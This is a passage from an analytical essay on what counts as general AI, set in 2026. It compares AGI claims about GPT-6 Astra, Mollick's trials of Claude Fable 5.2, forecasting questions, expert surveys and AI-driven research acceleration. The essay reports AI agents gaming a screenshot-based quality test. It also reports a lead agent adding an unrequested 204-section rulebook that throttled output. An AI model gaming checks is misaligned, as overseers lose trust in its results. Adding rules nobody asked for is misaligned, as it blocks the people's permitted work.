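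The paper offers two ways to score a system once the tasks are fixed. One is its average performance on tasks drawn at random. The other is a tail score, which is the highest score the system meets or exceeds on all but a small share δ of the tasks. Suppose a system scores 0.9 on 92% of the tasks it meets and 0.2 on the remaining 8%.

| | 8% of tasks are weak spots | 12% of tasks are weak spots |
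|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Tail score if δ is 10% | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Tail score if δ is 5% | 0.2 | 0.2 |

When the tolerance δ is zero, the tail score is the floor, meaning the system's lowest score on any task that can arise. When δ is 10%, the tail score excludes the system's weak spots as long as they make up no more than 10% of the work. If they come to make up 12%, the tail score drops sharply, even though the system hasn't changed.

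*The Relativity of AGI* argues that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can disqualify a system as an AGI if the change brings in tasks from what the paper calls a "cliff set", where performance drops sharply. KataGo's ring positions are one example, and the nearly solved boards that Bhatia's puzzle network failed on are another.

How much this matters depends on what counts as a small change. If only 1% of the tasks change, an average score between 0 and 1 can't fall by more than 0.01, so only a system already close to the pass mark would lose its status. The score can fall much further if there are many new tasks that merely look similar to the old ones. For example, Bhatia's network is almost perfect on random boards but would do badly if most boards were one move from the end.

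The paper also argues that no computer program could correctly decide, for every possible system, whether that system is an AGI. The same kind of limit applies to very simple questions about programs, such as whether a given program will ever stop. Evaluators can still collect evidence by sampling. If a system passes all of 300 tasks drawn at random from the chosen mix, they can be 95% confident that it would fail fewer than 1% of such tasks.

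Which system does better overall depends on the mix of tasks, but most plausible mixes give the same verdict, so enthusiasts and sceptics have limited freedom to choose one that suits them. Of the two invented systems introduced at the beginning, one is uneven and the other is broad but mediocre. The uneven system scores 40 at finding a room in an unfamiliar building, and the broad one scores 101. On the other four tasks, the uneven system averages 172.5 and the broad one 102.75. The uneven system therefore has the higher average unless finding rooms makes up more than 53% of the work. A translation agency, a bank and a software company would all prefer it, but a delivery company might not.

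### The claims of September 2026

Claims that AGI has arrived rarely come with a list of tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, reported the same day that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, considered it an AGI. In a fuller interview published the next day (Thompson, 2026, *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*), Brockman called the release the start of "the AGI era" and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

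Brockman was more cautious in another part of the interview. According to 卜's Chinese summary, *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”，跨越了“应用门槛”*, he said that AI would cross most people's threshold for AGI at some point, perhaps with the previous model, Astra or the next one. This claim is about a period, so no single test result could confirm or refute it.

Jensen Huang said more bluntly that "AGI has arrived", a remark Revell (2026) reported on September 8 in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. According to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, this was his second such announcement of the year, and in the first he had cited the popularity of AI agents. Nvidia sells the chips on which developers train these models, so Huang has a financial interest in the claim. That doesn't make it false, but it is a reason to ask what standard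 he was applying, and he didn't give one.

On September 10, the AGI Society compared Astra with tests of general intelligence that researchers have proposed over the years. These include Turing's imitation game, the coffee test, Nilsson's employment test, and ten tasks proposed by Marcus and Miles Brundage.

The Society also collected Astra's published scores:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (the hardest mathematics problems in that benchmark) | 97.6% |
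| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer) | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | 41.4% |

The tests differ in difficulty, so these scores can't establish an uneven profile, even though they look like one. A score of 41.4% on one test could be further above the human level than a score of 97.6% on another. Identifying the system's relative strengths and weaknesses would require a human baseline for each test.

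Many of the proposed tests had no result for Astra. The AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must produce something that its designers can't explain from its design. Missing results don't count as passes or failures, so they don't support either Huang and Brockman or the critics.

The Society also distinguishes what one model can do from what AI as a whole can do. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI released its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. A more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra then put it into a form that a computer could check. Crediting Astra with the discovery combines the strengths of two systems, much as Muehlhauser's Kludge AI does, and a combined profile will always look more general than that of either system alone.

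### What Claude Fable 5.2 did not notice

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, defines AGI in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) as an AI that matches most human experts at most of the intellectual tasks a person can do on a computer. This definition leaves out physical work, dealing with people, and most whole jobs, because using a computer is only one of the many tasks they involve. After testing Claude Fable 5.2 before its release in November, Mollick called it "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI".

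Mollick had already used the label in April 2025, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), for models that were superhuman in some areas but so unreliable that users often needed human expertise to tell where the models worked. Mollick found the weaknesses of Fable 5.2 harder to describe because they were no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts.

The essay covers tasks from several fields, and 新智元's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), a Chinese report on it, describes the later ones in detail.

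| Task | What Fable 5.2 did | What it missed or left undone |
|---|---|---|
| Turn a tiny USB keyboard into a game console, with no public instructions | Wrote six working games at the first attempt | Mollick mentions nothing |
| Launch a business that needs 20 minutes of attention a month | Screened 22 ideas and read public agendas from 201 local governments to build a demonstration | The systems needed to run the business were not yet in place |
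| Recreate a famously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941 | Built a website on 35 works, in which Mollick found no major errors | The first version was dull and the next was childish |
| Write an original research paper on entrepreneurship | At first reading, exceeded what Mollick expects of a second-year doctoral student | The paper grew to 182 pages |

The business plan would have impressed Mollick if a team of MBA students had produced it. Fable 5.2 put its own chance of success at 20% to 40%. Mollick stopped the trial before the business opened because he feared customers would pay for something poor. The trial therefore shows that the model can plan a business, but not that it can run one.

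The gaps were clearest in the longest trial. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to lead teams of AI agents in building three-dimensional worlds using only code. The teams built 328 worlds in two days, but the quality varied and the teams repeated one another. Three teams independently made a whirlwind of animals, one with reindeer, one with manta rays and one with storks. Mollick told them to stop building new worlds and polish the ones they had.

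The agents turned "polish" into a test in which a new version of a world had to beat the old one on 12 fixed screenshots, judged blind by a panel of AIs. Teams soon learned to improve only what the 12 screenshots showed. The lead agent noticed, banned the practice and wrote stricter rules. By the next morning there was an 84-section manual that Mollick had not asked for. Each new problem led to another rule and no rules were removed, so 12 days later the manual had 204 sections and 87,500 words. A world now needed three stages of approval, which took about a day, and output fell from hundreds of new worlds a day to about a dozen.

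Part of that fall was what Mollick had asked for. The rest came from bureaucracy, which he dealt with as a company might, by having Fable 5.2 set up a separate team of consultants. Their report was too long and dense to read closely, but output recovered to more than 30 worlds a day and most of the quality checks stayed in place.

新智元 concludes that the AI noticed none of these problems by itself. This slightly overstates it, because the lead agent caught the teams that were optimizing for the screenshots, though it treated this as a fault to patch. Nearly every project had AI critics or judges that found and fixed errors, but none flagged that the paper was too long, the worlds too repetitive or the website no fun. Mollick had to raise these problems, and the AI then corrected the website's faults in minutes. The AI's weakness was therefore in noticing problems it could already fix.

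It is unclear how much of this is due to the model. Mollick admits that "polish" was a vague instruction and wonders whether some of the trouble came from poor management. Mollick also remarks that if building a bureaucracy disqualifies a system from general intelligence, many people would be disqualified too. The trials had no human teams for comparison, and Mollick chose the tasks and judged most of the results alone. The education writer Stephen Downes found the results convincing, but says in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Downes, 2026) that the model cost too much to try the same things.

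The trials do weaken Todd's point that AI can't manage anything lasting more than a couple of days. Besides the worlds, 新智元 describes an operating system that more than 1,000 of Fable 5.2's agents built in eight days, starting from an empty folder. The prototype starts up on a laptop and has windows, file storage and a login screen. AI could not do work of that length when Todd wrote. Mollick's agents did, however, lack a sense of when to stop.

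### Five verdicts

The five positions differ on more than whether AGI is here. The table shows how each applies to the two models.

| Position | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths hide weaknesses | Not AGI until it proves robust in open-ended work | Not AGI, because a person had to notice when the work went wrong |
| No human is good at everything | AGI | AGI, since people also build bureaucracies |
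| Only the floor counts | Undecided, because nobody has published a full profile with human baselines | Not yet at expert level, if judgement is on the list |
| Generality is the wrong goal | Not a useful question; its fast learning of unfamiliar games matters more | Not a useful question; its work on an undocumented keyboard matters more |
| It depends on the tasks | Undefined, because Huang and Brockman named no tasks | "Almost", for the computer tasks in Mollick's definition |

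The "yes" in the second row follows from what Chen and colleagues claimed about earlier models. It would be in doubt only if one of the newer models had a weakness far outside the human range. A poor sense of when to stop is not such a weakness, because people often have it too. Repeatedly miscounting a few mugs might be, but we can't tell from Humanity's First Exam, which has no human score for repeated attempts.

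New evidence could settle only some of these disagreements. A published profile would show whether Astra's floor is within the normal human range. Giving the system and human teams the same long, open-ended projects would test Marcus's doubt about robustness, especially if the evaluators gave no feedback and checked whether the system noticed when its work had gone wrong. Neither result would change the minds of Goldfeder and colleagues, because they object to the goal. *The Relativity of AGI* would still require Huang and Brockman to name their tasks, even if they were right about every task they had in mind.

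## What does a forecast of general AI put a date on?

Jensen Huang and Greg Brockman could announce AGI without defining it, but a forecast needs criteria, because without them it could never turn out wrong. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts into a single estimate, has two questions on general AI, both from 2020. Each lists tests that a single system must pass.

Anthony (2020) asks the less demanding question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. Metaculus asks the stricter one, *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Manifold's prediction market of the same title uses the stricter criteria and includes the condition that at least some humans could complete every test.

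| Question | Test | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | Pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Disputed |
| Weakly general | Score 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | Probably met |
| Weakly general | Reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Score met; training condition very hard to check |
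| Weakly general | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone, after less than 100 hours of play | Unmet in February 2026 |
| Stricter | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to expose the machine | Not demonstrated |
| Stricter | Assemble a detailed model car, such as a 1:8 scale Ferrari, from instructions written for people | Not demonstrated |
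| Stricter | Average 90% on a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in each | Probably within reach |
| Stricter | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt | Probably within reach |

Ethan Mollick, who later called Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, counted three of the four weaker tests as passed in February 2026, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He said GPT-3 had passed the Winograd schemas, GPT-4 the SAT and GPT-4.5 the Turing test, leaving only the Atari game. His count combines three systems, but the question requires a single system. That probably matters little, since a current model should be able to do whatever GPT-3 and GPT-4 could.

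The condition on training data is harder to apply. Developers train current models on so much text that it very likely includes more than ten SAT exams, and they seldom publish its contents. Read literally, the condition could disqualify a model that answered every question correctly.

The Turing test is doubtful for another reason. The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest, was last held in 2019, and no program ever won its silver medal, so someone has to decide what would count as an equivalent test today. Metaculus's administrators noticed that past Loebner judges had asked Winograd questions, and concluded that judges should be trying to expose the machine. GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute test, which may not be hard enough. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this is the hardest of the four tests because it is the only adversarial one. A judge could ask for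 something that commercial models refuse to write, and the model would fail because of its developer's rules.

### Waiting for an Atari game

A system passes a conjunctive test only when it passes the last part, as the derivation for the asymmetry objection showed. If Mollick's count is right, the date for the weakly general question now depends mostly on when someone gets a suitable system through *Montezuma's Revenge*, a 1984 platform game, and reports it.

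General-purpose models have since finished much longer games. Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, describes how GPT-6 Astra won NetHack, a dungeon game that many devoted players never win, on its third attempt. Earlier models had struggled in January using a harness that Kenny built by hand, whereas Astra wrote its own. Astra also completed the puzzle game Portal at a cost of $571, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, report that four agents defeated the game's final dragon in 27 hours and 14 minutes, after dying 605 times.

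None of these results counts towards the Metaculus question, which requires a different game. The Minecraft and NetHack runs would also have broken its rules, which allow only the picture on the screen and the standard controls. The Minecraft agents wrote 2,783 programs for a software library that moved the players, and Astra played NetHack through a text terminal and could consult the game's source code. The four Minecraft players also played for a total of 109 hours, about 27 each, which is slightly over the question's limit.

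Forecasters have repeatedly changed the date. Lifeboat Foundation's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023) reports that in July 2023 they expected weakly general AI to arrive in January 2026, about 25 years sooner than they had expected in early 2020. The table adds Metaculus estimates from around the start of 2025, the middle of that year, and October 30, 2025.

| Time of forecast | Expected date | Time remaining |
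|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | January 2026 | 30 months |
| Around January 2025 | December 11, 2026 | About 23 months |
| Mid-2025 | May 2, 2027 | About 22 months |
| October 30, 2025 | October 17, 2027 | Just under 24 months |

Throughout 2025, a year of rapid progress, forecasters' combined estimate for weakly general AI stayed about two years away. Some forecasters may have been reading the criteria more closely. In Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet against it, citing *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a unified system. Others may have been forecasting whatever the words "general AI" suggested to them, and the combined estimate doesn't distinguish the two groups.

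On the stricter question, Metaculus forecasters in early 2025 expected such a system in April 2030. By October 2025, they expected it in June 2033. In November 2026, the estimate from about 1,900 forecasters was April 15, 2030.

According to its text on Manifold, this question can resolve without anyone running the tests. It can resolve through a demonstration, a credible statement by the developers that their system meets the criteria, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts. The 2030 date is therefore partly a forecast of what developers will say and what those three voters will believe. Brockman's remark that "we're there" didn't resolve the question, because he said nothing about model cars or two-hour conversations.

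People disagree about whether the criteria are too hard or too easy. An AI that could do all office work would transform the economy, but it would fail if it couldn't assemble a toy Ferrari. The software researcher Andy Matuschak called GPT-4 "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI" and thought Metaculus's criteria described something closer to a weak superintelligence. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* stood at 76% for yes. The argument for yes is that a rigid system that couldn't acquire new abilities might pass. Only seven people had traded in that market, so the argument is more informative than the percentage.

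### Eight tasks out of ten

In December 2024, Gary Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage agreed on a bet with a more forgiving rule. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by then:

1. Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarize it without spoilers or inventions.
2. Read a new novel and answer questions about its plot, characters and motives.
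3. Write engaging obituaries and short biographies without made-up facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description.
7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help.
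9. Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries with little or no human help.
10. Translate proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

This rule lets a system skip its two worst tasks, but three of the ten call for prize-winning work, so it must do at least one of those. If the rule required all ten, AI would need to write great novels, write great films and make great discoveries, and the date would probably depend on which of the three it achieved last. One reader commented that these tasks verge on superintelligence, since few people could do any of them.

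A single task can also include a requirement that resembles a conjunctive test. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the tenth task, Marcus and Brundage proposed testing the AI on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and requiring success on every one. An AI with an independent 97% chance of success on each paper would pass only 54% of the time.

Under the bet, a task also doesn't count as failed just because nobody has worked on it, as with the neglected Atari game. The judges are to decide whether the task is technically feasible at modest cost, for which the bet suggests about a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. The ten tasks must not require ten completely separate systems, though some tailoring is acceptable. The bet leaves out robotics, partly so that the result wouldn't depend on unpredictable advances in hardware.

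The bet's budget matters for the video-game task. GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC Prize's unfamiliar games in the harness that preserved its reasoning, and that result is the more relevant one because the budget covers weeks of preparation. The Minecraft agents had iron tools after 14 minutes, which is quick enough for "the basics", but Minecraft is hardly new to a model trained on text about it.

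Brundage offered ten-to-one odds, staking $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000. As a purely financial bet, this would make sense only for someone at least 91% sure of winning. In early 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance. They also gave a 99% chance that AI would reliably answer questions about novels before 2030, and 90% for the proof translation. They evidently thought that AI was close to doing some of the tasks but unlikely to do eight by the end of 2027. The bet is unresolved, and Marcus still uses the list. The AGI Society notes that he cited these criteria in reply to Huang's announcement.

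### Two dates 69 years apart

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The survey took place in October 2023 (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023), seven months after GPT-4 came out, so the answers are now mainly of historical interest.

Some researchers estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others estimated when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that someone could build machines to do any job better and more cheaply than people. Both groups were asked to consider what would be feasible, even if nobody adopted it, and to ignore work where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

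| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% date in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines better at every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| All occupations fully automatable | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better than people should also be able to do every occupation. The milestone for occupations should therefore arrive no later than the one for tasks, yet its median forecast date was 69 years later.

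Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they point out differences between the two sets of questions. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, researchers had to consider several specific ones, including one they thought would be among the last to be automated.

That last difference seems the more likely cause, because only an extraordinary disruption could add 69 years. "Every task" is abstract, so a respondent may answer from a general impression of AI progress. A respondent who has just picked the hardest occupation they can think of will estimate a date for that one, which is the right method for a milestone that is reached only when the last item is complete. If so, the date for tasks may be earlier because researchers failed to imagine the hardest ones.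 They may also doubt that a job is just a collection of tasks, since a surgeon has to combine skills that could be tested separately.

A date like 2116 can also depend heavily on the statistical method. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that each researcher gives only a few pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts must fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and both steps involve judgement. Suppose a researcher's furthest answer is a 30% chance within 50 years. If general AI has the same chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't yet arrived, the probability reaches 50% after 97 years. If the probability rises in a straight line, it reaches 50% after 83.

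AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 with more than 1,000 researchers. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of those problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

Another survey, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, began in June 2025 and put the chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 60%. *Introducing LEAP* says the average expert gave a 23% chance to "rapid" progress by 2030. In that scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any software engineer, compresses years of research into days and develops cancer cures by itself. A commenter argues that the summary misreports the experts' answers. Even if the summary is accurate, the 23% applies to all these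 achievements together, and the experts could have given some of them much higher odds separately.

### Were the forecasters too slow?

Forecasts about single measures are easier to score. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
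| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long people take | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

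Todd was more optimistic than most about the first two but still underestimated progress on them. Superforecasters, who have the best records in forecasting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted for the next six months usually took six to 18 months.

Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he assumed it might slow down again. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. A rise from 2% to 4% may represent as much progress as a later rise from 10% to 20%, so a test on which models score only a few percent can be nearly solved within a couple of years.

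The table is weaker evidence of a general bias than it appears. The same acceleration lay behind all five rows, so forecasters may have made one mistake rather than five. Todd also chose which forecasts to review. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd may turn out to have been too optimistic about AI companies' revenue.

Forecasts of general AI don't show the same error so far. The 2023 forecast of weakly general AI by January 2026 was too early, and it is the only forecast in this section whose date has passed without the event happening. This is largely because the question required a single system to pass all four tests. If three tests had been enough, and the separate models had counted as one system, GPT-4.5 would have completed the set in 2025, and the forecast would have been too late, like most in Todd's table. Forecasters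 could have underestimated AI progress and still named a date that was too early, because the date depended on an Atari game that few developers had any reason to attempt.

It is too soon to judge the other forecasts. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers moved their median date for machines that are better than humans at every task from 2060 to 2047, which suggests that they came to think their earlier dates were too late. Their misjudgement of mathematics also suggests that their forecasts are too late. But mathematics turned out to be one of AI's strongest fields, and the date when machines are better at every task depends on the field where AI is weakest. A forecaster who learned from the mathematics results should bring forward the date for solving hard problems by decades, but the date for assembling a model car by much less.

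### Writing a better question

The four forecasts differ in what they leave open.

| | Metaculus, weakly general | Metaculus, stricter | Marcus and Brundage | Grace and colleagues, every task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | Varies by test | Varies by test | From ordinary adults to prize-winners | "Human workers" |
| Tasks | Four | Four | Ten | All, with no list |
| Rule | Pass all | Pass all | Pass eight | Pass all |
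| Harness | Specified only for the Atari game | Suitable robot hardware allowed | Some tailoring, within a budget | "Unaided", otherwise open |
| One system? | Yes | Yes | Not ten separate ones | Not required |

Public predictions are often vaguer still. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI in two to three years and defines it as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. Early in 2026, as Todd noted, he had said it could arrive in five years. Without a list of abilities or a rule for combining them, it is hard to tell whether he changed his mind about AI's progress or about how broad the range must be.

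Todd prefers to forecast narrower milestones, such as AI that can replace a leading AI project's entire programming staff, or AI that can automate AI research. In early 2026 he put the chance of AI being able to automate AI research before 2029 at about 25%. These milestones avoid arguments over the word "general", but they still need a baseline and a harness. "Automate" could mean working with no people or with one supervisor for every thousand agents.

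A better question about general AI might be when a single publicly sold system, with only the tools and memory its developer supplies to every customer, will match the median qualified professional on at least 45 of 50 listed tasks. The question would specify the time and money allowed for each task, and whether the system must succeed once or nine times out of ten. Forecasters could give a second date for all 50 tasks, and a third for any combination of systems. The gaps between the dates would show how much delay they expect from the last few tasks and from combining abilities in one system.

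Someone also has to run the tests for such a question. The 50 tasks will include some that no company finds worth attempting, and without funding to test AI on those, the date could again depend on a task that AI could do but nobody has tried.

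## Do effects, risks and legal duties wait for generality?

Much of what people expect from general AI depends on narrower abilities, and some of it has already begun, so the date on which AI becomes general matters less than it otherwise would. Agents built on models with uneven abilities do a growing share of the research at AI companies, and these models already fall under the companies' own safety rules and EU law.

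### Research tasks that agents finish alone

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates the share of tasks from OpenAI's researchers that AI agents complete without human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

The success rate depends heavily on the kind of task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. If failures were independent, a project that needed one task of each kind would succeed without help about 20% of the time. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so choosing more suitable tasks could explain part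 of the rise since March.

A success rate doesn't show how much time the agents save, because someone has to write the instructions and check the results. Suppose a researcher delegates 100 three-hour tasks, spends half an hour per task on instructions and checking, and redoes every failure from scratch. At March's 23% success rate, the work takes 281 hours, compared with 300 without agents. At October's 46%, it takes 212. If instructions and checking take an hour per task, the totals are 331 and 262, so in March the agents would have slowed the researcher down. Researchers can do better by not delegating the tasks that agents usually fail.

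### How much does a weak step cost?

A similar calculation applies to a whole research programme. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about computers with several processors. If half the work becomes ten times faster and the other half doesn't change, the whole job takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, so it is about 1.8 times faster.

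| Speed-up of the strong half | Speed-up of the weak half | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | None | 1.8 times |
| 100 times | None | 2.0 times |
| 10 times | 2 times | 3.3 times |
| 10 times | 10 times | 10 times |

Once the strong half is ten times faster, the weak half takes up 91% of the remaining time. Speeding up the strong half further achieves almost nothing, while doubling the speed of the weak half nearly doubles the speed of the whole. An uneven system can therefore have a real effect long before it is general, but the largest effects depend on improving its weaknesses.

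The formula assumes that the weak half stays the same size. A commenter on the LessWrong post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more* suggests that a company would move resources to whatever was slowing it down, though perhaps not fast enough to keep pace with AI. Researchers can also replace scarce work with plentiful work, such as by running many experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run.

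Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looks at results instead of activity. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration.

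The formula predicts this sort of result, with eight times the code and about twice the progress. An eightfold gain on 54% of the work, with no gain on the rest, would give an overall gain of 1.9 times. The match proves little, because lines of code and benchmark scores measure different things, and METR's assessment was not a controlled experiment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the acceleration is clear only when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models.

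Anthropic's own index of automation is harder to reconcile with the 1.9. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Even if that 26% had taken no time, the formula would give a speed-up of only 1.35. The difference may come from Claude speeding up the work that people led, or from something other than AI assistance.

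According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR reported no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, along with most of the evidence METR found most informative. The next year or two should provide a better test. If nearly half of the work can't be sped up, progress should level off at a little over twice the old rate. If progress reaches four or five times the old rate, that work must have become faster too, or the company must have found ways around it.

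### Work that a program can't check

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to stay weak at open-ended steps. They see a "growing chasm" between its performance on open-ended tasks and on tasks whose results are easy to verify. Most evaluations of whether AI can automate AI research use easily verified tasks, so the researchers had leading agents carry out open-ended research and write papers. Expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

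This result is consistent with METR's estimate, which covers clearly defined tasks. Leading conferences and journals reject most human papers too, so how much we can conclude from the rejections depends on how people would have done with the same time and budget. The result also fits the complaints of OpenAI's researchers, who told interviewers that agents have poor research judgement and produce "AI slop".

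The same interviews suggest that the gap may be narrowing. When asked about specific ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, researchers said that people had come up with them, but they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. These are impressions from inside one company, but they concern open-ended work, which benchmarks mostly don't measure.

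A single field can also include both checkable and open-ended work. On October 6, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results, with formal versions of many of the proofs that a computer can check. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised 14 others. People still have to check the proofs that have no formal version, and faster agents add to that work.

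Kapoor and colleagues expect society to change more slowly than AI, because organizations, professions and regulators take time to adapt. They give medicine as an example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. If discovery takes four years and trials take eight, discovering drugs instantly would make the whole process only 1.5 times faster. Kapoor and colleagues treat this as the start of the analysis, and then ask whether computer simulations or new regulatory procedures could shorten the trials.

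Narayanan and Kapoor had made a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, comparing AI to electricity and the internet. If they are right, generality is also a poor threshold because even a fully general system would have to wait for the drug trials. Their opponents would reply that such a system could redesign the institutions as well as the drugs, but the institutions would still have to agree to the changes.

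### Will uneven systems replace workers?

Morris and colleagues propose that an AI system's effect on jobs depends partly on how even its capabilities are. A very uneven system should tend to complement workers, because people's skills become more valuable where the system is weak. A system with even capabilities might have little effect until it offered better value than a worker, and then quickly replace workers across whole jobs.

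If a job has ten tasks and an AI system is slightly worse than the worker at all of them, the employer has no reason to use it, but a small improvement would make it better than the worker at every one. A system that is much better at seven of the tasks and much worse at three is useful immediately, though the employer still needs someone to do the other three.

However, the employer may need fewer people. If AI makes each of 100 workers 1.8 times as productive, about 55 of them can do what all 100 did before. Whether the other 45 keep their jobs depends on whether customers want 1.8 times as much of the product. A system can therefore complement every worker who stays and still reduce employment. As an exception to their hypothesis, Morris and colleagues also allow that a system competent at everything could replace workers in sectors where it was exceptionally strong, well before it reached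 the higher levels of AGI.

Nobody has properly tested the hypothesis that uneven AI systems complement workers, because no leading system has an even profile of abilities to compare them with. Todd's review found that forecasters had been right to expect no large effect on employment by late 2026. The hypothesis could explain that result, but so could businesses being slow to adopt AI.

AI companies adopt their own products quickly, so their staff offer early evidence of how agents affect work. Anthropic's engineers now direct and review code that Claude writes, so Claude complements their work. OpenAI's survey of 101 people suggests that agents could also substitute for workers. Asked what they would hypothetically give up to keep the best agents for three months, respondents gave a median answer of 40% of their team's headcount. Both companies' agents have uneven abilities, so people can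 regard an agent as a substitute for some of their colleagues despite its weaknesses. But the survey answers were hypothetical, and OpenAI was still hiring for its safety research.

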